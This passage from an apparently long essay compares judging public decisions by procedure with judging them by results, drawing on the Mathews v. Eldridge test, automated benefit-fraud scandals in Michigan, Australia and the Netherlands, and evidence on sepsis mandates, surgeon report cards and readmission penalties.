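Suppose an agency stops 1,000 people's disability benefits in a year. Anyone who wins an appeal gets the money back, so the harm from a mistake is what the person suffers while waiting. Suppose that harm is worth $10,000 per mistake. A hearing before each cut-off costs $1,000, including benefits paid until the hearing to people who turn out to be ineligible, so hearings for everyone cost $1 million. If they would prevent 33 mistakes, they would avoid $330,000 of harm, which is less than the hearings cost, so the test does not require them. If the recipients are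 destitute and each mistake does $40,000 of harm, preventing the same 33 mistakes is worth $1.32 million, and the test requires hearings.

The Court used roughly this reasoning to distinguish Eldridge from the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the Court thought most recipients would have other means of support. It also expected hearings to prevent fewer mistakes in disability cases, which are usually decided on doctors' reports, than in welfare cases, which often depend on whether someone is telling the truth. Justice William Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, replied in dissent that creditors had taken the Eldridges' home and furniture, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed.

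The figure of 33 mistakes comes from the government's estimate that officials eventually reversed 3.3% of terminations, not counting those they corrected at the first stage of appeal. Including those raises the rate to 12.2%. In the example, preventing 122 mistakes would save $1.22 million, enough to justify the hearings even for people who are not destitute. That overstates the benefit, because the first stage typically took only two months, so mistakes corrected there caused less hardship. Eldridge's supporters preferred a third figure, 58.6%, which covered only people who had lost at the first stage and appealed again.

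None of these figures is a true error rate. Claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was unreasonable, and people who were wrongly cut off but never appealed are not counted. The Court called the figures relevant but not controlling, and gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures were fair. A judge applying the test knows what to compare, but in practice must guess at most of the quantities.

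### Accuracy and respect

*Mathews* treats procedure mainly as a way to avoid mistakes. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that this leaves out another reason for hearings, that people deserve a say in decisions about their own lives, whatever the result. *Goldberg* mentions dignity, but mainly as a reason to pay welfare without interruption.

Suppose an agency stops a man's benefits without a hearing or an explanation, and he turns out to have had a full-time job and no right to them. If hearings exist only to prevent mistakes, he has lost nothing, although the agency was lucky and its habits will eventually hurt someone else. If hearings also show respect, the agency wronged him anyway. The Supreme Court accepted something like the second view in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), holding that Chicago schools had violated pupils' rights by suspending them without a hearing, even if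 the pupils deserved suspension. But pupils who deserved it could recover no more than a dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them.

Suppose a woman receives a full and courteous hearing, but the official believes a mistaken witness and stops benefits to which she is entitled. She has no complaint about how the agency treated her, but she still cannot pay her rent. Someone who values hearings for their accuracy can say only that no affordable procedure prevents every mistake. She needs an appeal in which someone checks whether the decision was right. Respect is a real reason to hold hearings, but it depends partly on accuracy, because listening to someone shows little respect if nothing they say could change the result.

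### Harmless errors

Courts also consider results through harmless-error review, which lets a decision stand if the official's procedural mistake made no difference to it. Due process is therefore a hybrid of judging by process and judging by results.

In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), Woodrow Sanders, a veteran, said that an exploding bazooka had damaged his right eye in the Second World War. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused him benefits without properly telling him which evidence he had to supply and which it would collect. A lower court presumed that such a mistake was harmful. The Supreme Court held that the person challenging a decision must normally show how the mistake hurt him, and that Sanders had not done so.

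The rule avoids repeating hearings that would end the same way. But a claimant who never learned what evidence he needed may be unable to say what he would have found. The reviewing judge sees a file that the faulty procedure helped to create, and already knows that the claimant lost. An agency also has less reason to follow proper procedure in cases that claimants usually lose. Courts make an exception when the decision-maker has a financial stake in the result. They set aside the decision without asking whether an impartial decision-maker would have reached the same one.

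### Michigan's automated accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud. The system compared people's claims with their employers' records. When they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud, and the agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the $52 million system's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

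MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The state then reviewed more than 20,000 fraud claims and found that 93% were wrong. Bridge Magazine published that figure alongside interviews with people who had lost wages or gone bankrupt. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the accusation. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A low number of appeals would therefore not have shown that the system worked.

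In 2018, the journalist Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that a fuller review had found 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS made alone to be wrong, along with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled easier cases, so their involvement need not explain the whole difference. If it did, a $500 check would be worth its cost whenever a false accusation did more than about $1,200 of harm. But 44% is still a terrible error rate, and having an employee look at the system's output does not give the accused person a hearing before an impartial official.

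Michigan fought the victims' lawsuit for years, arguing that they could not claim damages. The state's supreme court ruled against the state in 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. About 40,000 people had been accused, but the lawyers' list of those eligible had only about 8,100 names, according to the AI Incident Database. Because of a six-month time limit on claims against the state, the settlement covered only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. Split equally among those eligible, the $20 million comes to about $2,500 each before legal fees.

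### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Its welfare department had long compared benefit records with tax records, and staff had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. In 2015 the department began automating this work under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, and it was soon sending up to 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to prove that they didn't owe a debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, whereas previously the department had to establish that they did.

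The calculation itself was faulty. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the department took annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging makes it look as if the student earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and was therefore overpaid, when the student earned nothing in that period.

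The government said in 2017 that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing. That figure omits people who owed less than the department claimed, and those who paid because they could not find their payslips. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, so even correct demands were unlawful if they had no other basis. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

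Recipients could appeal, and some won. By 2017 members of the appeals tribunal were rejecting debts based on averaged income. The department accepted each loss, did not appeal to a court that could have made a binding ruling, and went on averaging other recipients' income. A hearing can correct a single decision, but it does little about a faulty method if the agency can lose every case that someone brings and still keep using the method.

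The government settled a class action in 2020 by refunding or cancelling the debts and paying A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and revealed how officials had ignored legal warnings. The victims used this evidence to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

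Dutch parents could challenge demands to repay childcare benefits in court, but for years this did not protect them. The tax authority, which paid the benefits, applied an all-or-nothing rule when it pursued suspected fraud. A parent who could not document a small part of their own contribution to the childcare bill might have to repay the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule until October 2019. The parents had full hearings, but the results were still wrong because the rule the judges applied made the parents' explanations irrelevant.

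The tax authority also used an automated scoring system to select people for investigation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system marked thousands of applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully, because no human had decided to discriminate and staff had poorly understood the model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the consequences. A parliamentary inquiry took the same view.

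The rejection was surely right. Accepting the argument would have let an agency escape responsibility by understanding its own system as little as possible. It would also have made an applicant's treatment depend on someone's state of mind, as the law does for directors accused of bad faith, even though the applicant suffers the same harm either way.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. By late 2025, roughly 70,000 had applied for compensation, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. These figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate comparable with Michigan's, because they cover people who came forward, not everyone the tax authority had accused. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and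 €3.7 million in 2022 for related misuse of personal data, but fines are a weak deterrent when one part of the state pays them to another.

### When fair treatment changes results

Procedure matters for accuracy and as a form of respect. Psychologists add that people who feel an official has treated them fairly are more likely to cooperate, even when the decision goes against them. They call this treatment procedural justice, which means letting people explain themselves, treating them with respect, applying rules neutrally and giving reasons.

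Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested this idea with police in three American cities. They randomly assigned 120 small, high-crime areas to officers who had received 40 hours of training in procedural justice or to officers who had not. Observers found that the trained officers treated people more fairly and were less often disrespectful. They also made far fewer arrests, yet recorded crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the other areas. Residents of their areas were less likely to say that police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

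Only 28 officers took part, so a few unusual individuals could have affected the results. Residents of the two sets of areas also did not differ significantly in how legitimate they thought the police were, and this belief is supposed to make people cooperate. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review of 28 studies that similarly found that people who dealt with trained officers were more cooperative and more satisfied, but the effect on legitimacy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Fair treatment can apparently improve results, though perhaps not for the reason psychologists give. Nobody has shown that it would do the same in a benefits office, where claimants have less opportunity to help or obstruct the official.

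### The case against more procedure

Nicholas Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) argues that American government already has too much procedure, though lawyers tend to ask for more after a scandal. Even small requirements cause delay because they take up the time of a few overworked managers, and delay gives opponents time to lobby or wait for an election. About one in three legal challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. Agencies therefore work to protect their decisions from lawsuits, or avoid useful decisions that might provoke one.

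His main example concerns wetlands. After the Supreme Court ruled that two agencies had read the Clean Water Act too broadly, the agencies set out to define which waters the Act covered. They reviewed 1,200 scientific studies and answered more than a million comments. At the request of many states and landowners, they replaced a vague standard with a fixed distance from the nearest protected water. Several states then sued, partly because the fixed distance had not appeared in the original proposal, although some of them had asked for it. A court blocked the rule. Seventeen years after the Supreme Court's first ruling, there was still no settled replacement.

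Defenders of procedure say that it stops powerful interests from bending agency decisions to their own advantage. Bagley replies that these interests are the best equipped to use procedure. In a study of 90 rules on toxic air pollution, industry submitted 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. Financial institutions and their representatives accounted for 93% of the outside contacts that regulators had before proposing a major restriction on banks' trading. These figures undermine the idea that equal rights to comment produce equal influence, though they don't prove that industry's comments were wrong.

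Some evidence goes against Bagley's claim about delay. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies still issued many of them, and fairly quickly. Bagley answers that the count mixes minor rules with the important ones that attract lawsuits, and that agencies may be issuing several weak rules in place of one strong one. Both points are fair, but they leave his claim supported more by examples than by measurement. In *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* (2019), Kathryn Kovacs objects that Bagley asks which procedures would be best without saying where officials and judges should find the ones that bind them now. Her answer is the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions.

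Bagley's examples mostly concern rules for whole industries, and he accepts that formal procedure may make an agency more legitimate when an individual's rights are at stake. A chemical company can hire lawyers to comment on a draft rule and will survive a delay, whereas people accused of fraud through MiDAS might not even have known about the accusation. Michigan could have dropped many of its requirements for making regulations and still given those people the notice and human check they lacked.

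But his point about who uses procedures does apply to benefits. A right to a hearing on request helps people who open the agency's letter, understand it and have time to respond, and they may not be the people most likely to suffer a mistake. An agency can reach the others by checking a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody has appealed, and reopening all similar cases when it finds a fault. This requires the agency to check the results of its decisions as well as whether it followed procedure, and it would have exposed the errors in Michigan and Australia far sooner than waiting for complaints.

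## American hospitals, judged by treatment steps and by results

The bodies that oversee American hospitals have judged them both by the treatment they give and by what happens to patients afterwards, sometimes for the same illness. They can judge results because a hospital usually learns within weeks that a patient has died or come back, whereas a benefits agency may never learn that a decision was wrong unless someone appeals.

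### The sepsis bundle

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors agree that hospitals should recognise and treat it early, and many hospitals use a bundle, a short list of steps to complete within a set number of hours. Staff take blood for a culture, in which a laboratory grows and identifies any bacteria. They measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They give antibiotics that work against many kinds of bacteria, because the culture result will come too late to guide the first dose. If the patient's blood pressure is low, they also give fluid through a vein.

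In April 2012 Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old from New York, cut his arm in gym class and died of sepsis within days. *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* reports that he had seen his paediatrician and visited an emergency department, but nobody recognised the signs. His parents campaigned for new rules, and New York State issued them in 2013.

New York required every acute care hospital to write and follow its own sepsis protocol, according to *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019). The protocol had to include antibiotics within three hours and, for patients with poor circulation, fluids within six. Hospitals also had to train their staff and report how often they followed the protocol and how their patients fared. The state publicly identifies hospitals where more or fewer sepsis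 patients die than expected, according to *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality* (Law, Bosch and colleagues, 2024). New York therefore combines prescribed steps, a management-based rule and published results.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, introduced a sepsis measure called SEP-1 in October 2015. It covers only treatment steps, which Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) list in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate must also get at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Some patients need a second lactate test within six hours. Those in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, need further treatment and a documented examination.

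A patient's care counts as a failure if staff miss even one required step. *State-level hospital compliance* (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) reports that hospitals complied with the whole bundle for an average of 49% of patients in 2017. Checking compliance also takes a lot of work. *Sepsis* (Singer, 2019) cites a review that found SEP-1 could involve up to 141 tasks and three hours of documentation for a single patient.

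### Fewer deaths in New York

Kahn and colleagues compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no sepsis mandate during the study. They examined 1,012,410 hospital stays between January 2011 and September 2015. In New York, the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3% before New York's sepsis mandate to 22.0% after it. In the other four states it fell from 22.0% to 19.1%, so the drop in New York was 1.4 percentage points larger.

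Their main estimate is larger, partly because New York's death rate had been falling more slowly than the other states' before the mandate. Kahn and colleagues projected the earlier trends forward and adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals. By the tenth quarter after the mandate, mortality in New York was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected, relative to the other states (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). If the mandate caused the whole difference, it saved about one sepsis patient in 31 that quarter.

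That estimate assumes that the old trends would have continued for two and a half years. When Kahn and colleagues compared New York only with states whose earlier trends had been similar, the estimate shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant. That comparison used a smaller sample, so it doesn't show that the effect was absent.

Critics had feared that a deadline would increase antibiotic use and therefore infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that multiplies when antibiotics kill its competitors. Among sepsis patients, these infections fell by 1.8 points relative to the other states. Kahn and colleagues could not tell whether infections rose among other patients, some of whom may have received antibiotics because doctors wrongly suspected sepsis.

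### More lactate tests across the country

Rhee and colleagues studied SEP-1 using the records of 117,510 patients in 114 hospitals, from two years before it began to two years after. They identified patients by signs such as low blood pressure and abnormal blood tests rather than by diagnosis, because hospitals that look harder for sepsis diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment saves no more lives.

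The share of patients who got a lactate test rose from 55% in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017, with a jump when SEP-1 began. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics was already rising before SEP-1 and did not rise faster afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% after it.

Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, so a study that counted only those deaths would have shown an improvement. Including discharges to hospices changed the result, because they rose from 6.3% to 7.2%.

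SEP-1 had its clearest effect on lactate testing, which hospitals can increase quickly and easily, for instance by having a computer prompt staff to order the test. But the test helps patients only if the result changes what doctors do, so testing alone was unlikely to save lives.

The study could have missed a real benefit. After adjustment, the odds of death or hospice discharge immediately after SEP-1 were 0.94 times what they had been, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 1.29. A fall of 3.2 percentage points from 20.3% would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.81, well inside that interval. But Rhee and colleagues also cite another study, of 11 hospitals in the University of Pittsburgh's health system, that found no effect on deaths either, so SEP-1 probably had a small effect or none.

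### Why New York may have done better

Rhee and colleagues point out that New York required more than SEP-1 did, including written protocols, staff training and reports on patient outcomes. Reporting outcomes could prompt a hospital to fix problems outside the bundle, such as a nurse who cannot reach a doctor at night. Nobody has separated the effect of reporting outcomes from the effects of training and protocols.

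The listed steps are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. *Decoding Sepsis* cites figures for New York in which completion of the three-hour bundle rose from 53.4% to 64.7% over 27 months. If that 11-point rise had caused the whole 3.2-point fall in the death rate, completing the bundle would have to cut a patient's risk of dying by 28 points, which is more than the average patient's entire risk. Completion may also have risen in the mandate's first year, before these figures begin, but even with a total rise of 30 points, each additional completed bundle would have to cut the risk by 11 points.

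New York also had more room to improve, since its death rate started over four points higher than the other states'. Kahn and colleagues warn that a similar mandate might achieve less where care is already good.

Rhee and colleagues suspect that part of New York's improvement came from diagnosing milder cases, but Kahn and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt this. After the mandate, quarterly sepsis admissions rose by 21% in New York and by 24% in the other states. Diagnosing milder cases may have lowered death rates everywhere, but it doesn't readily explain why New York's fell faster.

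Hospices are a more serious problem for the New York result, because Kahn and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital. If New York's hospitals increased their use of hospices faster than hospitals elsewhere, the mandate would appear to have prevented more deaths than it did. Kahn and colleagues found no increase in discharges to nursing and rehabilitation facilities, but this does not show whether discharges to hospices increased.

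Law and colleagues showed how much this choice can matter in a study of 666 safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients and send fewer patients to hospices than other hospitals do. They found that 174 did significantly worse than average on deaths in hospital, but 88 of those 174 no longer did when all deaths within 30 days were counted, wherever they occurred. New York ranks hospitals by deaths in hospital, so its rankings may partly reflect how readily a hospital sends dying patients elsewhere.

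New York's mandate probably saved lives, plausibly by requiring more than a checklist. The evidence that publishing outcomes saved lives is much weaker. Nobody has randomly assigned American hospitals to be judged by treatment steps or by results, though researchers have run such an experiment with maternity care in India.

### Why compliant care looks better than it is

Supporters of SEP-1 cite studies in which patients who received the complete bundle died less often than those who did not. But that difference could appear even if the bundle did nothing. Suppose 10% of straightforward patients die and 20% of complicated ones, whatever the hospital does. Staff complete the bundle for 70% of the straightforward patients but only 40% of the complicated ones, who need other treatment at the same time. With 100 patients of each kind, 15 of the 110 who got the complete bundle die (14%), as do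 15 of the other 90 (17%).

Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, found a similar pattern among 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of those whose care complied with SEP-1, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the rest. Clinicians who reviewed the records in detail found that patients whose care did not comply more often arrived without a fever, were confused, or needed a bedside procedure, such as insertion of a breathing tube. More than half also had another acute condition, such as heart failure.

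Before adjustment for differences between patients, compliance was associated with 40% lower odds of death. Adjusting for age and existing illnesses reduced the gap to 29%, and adding measures of how sick patients were on arrival reduced it to 14%. When the researchers also adjusted for complications they had found by reading the records, the odds of death were 8% higher with compliance. The apparent benefit may therefore come from differences between patients, but the confidence interval, from 39% lower to 91% higher, is too wide to show that the bundle is useless.

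It also shows how a good doctor can fail the measure. The most common failure, in 31% of non-compliant cases, was giving too little fluid within three hours. Late antibiotics accounted for only 16.5%. A doctor may deliberately give less fluid to a patient with heart failure because more could strain the heart, and SEP-1 can count that as poor care.

Speed may still matter for the sickest patients. Among those in septic shock, the estimate barely changed after adjustment and still favoured compliance, although there were too few of these patients for a firm conclusion. Singer notes that in an analysis of New York's records, early completion of the bundle was associated with lower mortality only in the one-third of patients who needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. A strict deadline is easier to defend for these patients than for everyone who might have sepsis.

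### Antibiotics for people without pneumonia

An earlier deadline, for treating pneumonia, affected patients who did not have the disease. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, adopted a standard that patients arriving with pneumonia should get antibiotics within four hours. Several studies had linked earlier antibiotics to better results, especially in older people, and hospitals' payments came to depend partly on meeting the standard.

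Doctors may need more tests to tell pneumonia from heart failure or bronchitis. A hospital will meet the deadline for giving antibiotics if it treats every plausible case on arrival, but may miss it if it waits for the tests. An overseer that checks only how quickly pneumonia patients got antibiotics will not notice the heart failure patients who got them too.

Demetrios Kyriacou writes in an editor's note published with Kahn and colleagues' study that later research found more patients wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia and given unnecessary antibiotics. The Joint Commission then revised the standard. Pneumonia patients may do better with early antibiotics, as the original studies found, but those studies did not show what would happen when doctors had to act before they knew who had pneumonia.

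England's National Health Service had a similar experience with sepsis. Singer reports that it tied 1% of each hospital's budget to several targets, including giving antibiotics within an hour of a sepsis diagnosis. Emergency departments then used far more antibiotics, including some that the same scheme was meant to restrict. Singer had also heard of hospitals prescribing antibiotics before a doctor had seen the patient. This last claim is anecdotal, but one would expect such behaviour when funding depends on meeting a one-hour deadline.

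### Report cards for heart surgeons

If doctors need freedom to adapt treatment, an overseer could publish their results instead of checking which steps they follow. New York did this for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. It began publishing each hospital's death rate in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

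A raw death rate would make surgeons who accept the sickest patients look worst. The states therefore used risk adjustment, which estimates how many of a surgeon's patients would have died under average care, given their recorded age and illnesses. A common version is

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average death rate

The formula corrects only for differences that appear in the data. Suppose the records include whether a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. Suppose also that half of diabetic patients have mild diabetes and half have severe diabetes, and that under average care 2% of the mild group and 6% of the severe group die. The formula then gives an expected death rate of 4% for diabetic patients. A surgeon of average skill who accepts only mild cases will have half as many deaths as expected, while an equally skilled surgeon who accepts only severe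 cases will have one and a half times as many.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) argue that surgeons may avoid sick patients even if the adjustment is right on average. Weak surgeons may do almost as well as strong ones with healthy patients, so they can hide their weakness by operating only on healthy patients. Sick patients' results also vary more, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, especially when the ranking depends on a small number of operations. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

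To test whether this harmed patients, Dranove and colleagues needed patients whom hospitals could not select, so they chose elderly people admitted with heart attacks. An ambulance usually takes these people to a nearby hospital whether or not a surgeon wants them. The researchers compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994, using the records of about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients.

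The death rate within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier researchers had taken a fall like this as evidence that report cards improved care, but the patients had also changed. Their average hospital spending in the year before surgery, which Dranove and colleagues used as a sign of illness, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. Prior spending did not fall in this way among heart attack patients.

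The heart attack patients as a group did no better, and the sicker ones did worse. Among those who had been in the hospital during the previous year, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point from 5.5%. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery overall, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. The sicker patients received fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery.

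The evidence on deaths is less clear. Mortality among the sicker heart attack patients rose significantly only if Dranove and colleagues assumed that New York's report cards took effect in 1993, by which time surgeons' names had appeared, rather than in 1991. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The study also covered only the first few years, and weak surgeons might improve or stop operating over a longer period.

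Even so, the study gives good reason to distrust a falling death rate among the people a surgeon has chosen to treat. Choosing easy cases is one of the forms of gaming described earlier. It was especially hard to detect here because the patients surgeons turned away did not appear in their results. The study included those patients by counting everyone who had a heart attack.

### Penalties for readmissions

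In 2010, Congress created a penalty for another outcome. Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, Medicare pays less to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days of going home. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Readmissions for these conditions fell, and supporters credited the programme.

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, checked whether the fall in readmissions was real. A patient in an observation stay may occupy an ordinary hospital bed and see the same doctors as other patients, but Medicare classes the visit as outpatient care, not an admission. The readmission measure therefore doesn't count patients who return for observation, and it doesn't track those whose first visit was an observation stay.

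Sabbatini and colleagues used 8.9 million hospital stays to compare the three penalised conditions with others that carried no penalties. The table shows the percentage of patients who returned within 30 days, before the programme and after the penalties began.

| | Penalised conditions | Other conditions | Extra change for penalised conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting admissions only | 22.14 to 20.65 | 18.24 to 17.11 | −0.35 points |
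| Counting observation stays too | 23.32 to 22.66 | 18.58 to 17.82 | +0.10 points |

When the researchers counted only admissions, the programme seemed to have reduced readmissions by 0.35 points, or about 40,000 a year. When they also counted observation stays, the remaining difference was 0.10 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In another comparison, readmissions for the three conditions fell by about half a point more at hospitals exempt from the penalties than at hospitals subject to them.

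Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), much of the same research team, found little sign that hospitals were reclassifying results to escape a penalty, although this looks like a case of it. In *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, they report that observation stays grew at nearly the same rate for penalised and other conditions. After the penalties began, the difference was 0.02 points a month.

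Hospitals also had a stronger reason to use observation stays than avoiding readmission penalties. Medicare's auditors were demanding repayment for short admissions that they thought should have been outpatient care. They identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, whereas readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022. Moving a patient from admission to observation can also cut the hospital's payment by more than 75%, so it would usually be an expensive way to avoid a penalty. Hospitals had probably done little to game the measure, but it became misleading anyway.

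The figures were distorted further when Medicare, as the programme was starting, began letting hospitals list up to 25 diagnoses on a claim instead of 9. Listing more diagnoses makes the same patients look sicker, so the expected number of readmissions rises after risk adjustment and the actual number looks better by comparison. Sabbatini and colleagues cite studies that attribute half to two-thirds of the early fall in readmissions to this change.

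### The dispute over deaths

Some doctors feared that the penalties would harm patients. A hospital can avoid a readmission by planning a patient's care at home. It can also avoid one by turning away someone who needs a bed, and a patient who dies at home doesn't count as a readmission.

In 2018 Rishi Wadhera and colleagues published a study of 8.3 million hospital stays. After the programme was announced, deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital rose faster than before among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. The increase came mainly from patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed care.

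Also in 2018, Rohan Khera and colleagues disagreed that the programme was responsible. They found that deaths after discharge among patients with heart failure or pneumonia had been rising before the programme began, and saw no significant change in the trend when Congress announced it or when the penalties started. Over the same period, fewer patients were dying in hospital. If hospitals keep more frail patients alive until discharge, or send more of them to hospices, deaths after discharge can rise without anyone receiving worse care.

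Counting deaths from the day of admission avoids this problem because it includes deaths wherever they occur. Wadhera and colleagues did this and found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days for any of the three conditions. This result makes it less likely that the penalties caused many deaths, but it does not rule out harm to some patients whom hospitals should have readmitted.

In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), Atul Gupta compared hospitals at greater risk of penalties with hospitals at lower risk. Gupta attributed about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties, and also found fewer deaths among heart attack patients. Some of the fall in readmissions came from better care, and some came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively.

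This is hard to reconcile with Sabbatini and colleagues' finding of no effect, but either result could be misleading. Comparing penalised conditions with others would hide the benefit if hospitals improved discharge planning for all their patients. Gupta could have attributed to the penalties gains that would have happened anyway, if hospitals at greater risk of penalties also had more room to improve. The penalties may have helped heart attack patients, but there is little evidence that they improved survival from heart failure or pneumonia.

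### Medicare's 2026 changes

Medicare is nonetheless relying more on results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, issued new rules for hospitals on 31 July 2026. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), from fiscal year 2030 hospitals will stop reporting two measures of whether they took steps to prevent blood clots, one of them specific to intensive care. They will instead report how many patients develop clots after surgery.

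The new measure is closer to what patients care about, but it will be noisier. Suppose a hospital performs 500 operations a year and each patient has a 1% chance of a clot. It will average five clots a year, but by chance it will have two or fewer in about 12% of years and eight or more in about 13%. A hospital that scans more patients will also find more clots and may look worse as a result. The measure covers only surgery, so it will exclude clots in patients admitted for pneumonia or a stroke.

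CMS is also changing five measures of deaths within 30 days, which affect hospitals' payments. It will add patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries, and use two years of data instead of three. If this doubles the number of patients per year, each hospital's score will be based on about a third more patients, and the data will be more recent. The larger number of patients should slightly reduce random variation in the scores, but it won't account for illnesses missing from the records.

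CMS will add sepsis readmissions to the penalty programme from fiscal year 2030, after two years of confidential reports showing each hospital what its penalty would have been. Sepsis Alliance (2025), a patients' charity, had supported measuring both readmissions and deaths, and wanted Medicare to keep SEP-1 as well because so much depends on the first few hours. Several medical societies would rather shift the focus from SEP-1 to risk-adjusted results, which would leave doctors freer to adapt treatment. CMS's summary of the July rule includes the readmission measure but no new measure of sepsis deaths.

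Readmission rates are a poor substitute for death rates as a measure of results, because a hospital that saves more frail patients will send home more people who are likely to return. The new penalty will also miss patients who come back for observation, unless CMS changes how it counts. Medicare's existing measures of "excess days in acute care" include time under observation and in emergency departments as well as readmissions. The July rule adds one of these measures for diabetes, but only to a programme in which hospitals lose money for failing to report their results, not for poor results.

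## Clinics and schools paid for effort or for results

Hospitals under different payment rules usually differ in other ways too, so it is hard to tell what effect the rules had. Researchers in the Indian state of Karnataka avoided this problem by randomly choosing which maternity doctors to pay for following guidelines and which to pay for healthier patients. Schools have also tried both kinds of payment, with pupils as well as teachers.

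### Two contracts for maternity care

Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, recruited private doctors who delivered babies in small rural clinics. Of the 140 who signed up, 135 stayed to the end. The researchers had offered 38 of them bonuses for following guidelines and 53 bonuses for results. The other 44, the control group, were offered no bonus. Every doctor received the same World Health Organization guidelines and a small fee each time the researchers visited, so the groups should have differed only in their bonuses.

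Under the guidelines contract, a clinic's score in each of five areas of care was the share of recommended steps that its patients received, such as blood pressure checks during labour. The results contract covered newborn deaths and three dangerous conditions in mothers: postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth, the leading cause of maternal death), pre-eclampsia (a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure) and sepsis.

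For each of the mothers' conditions, the results contract paid

bonus = rupees per percentage point × (threshold − clinic's rate)

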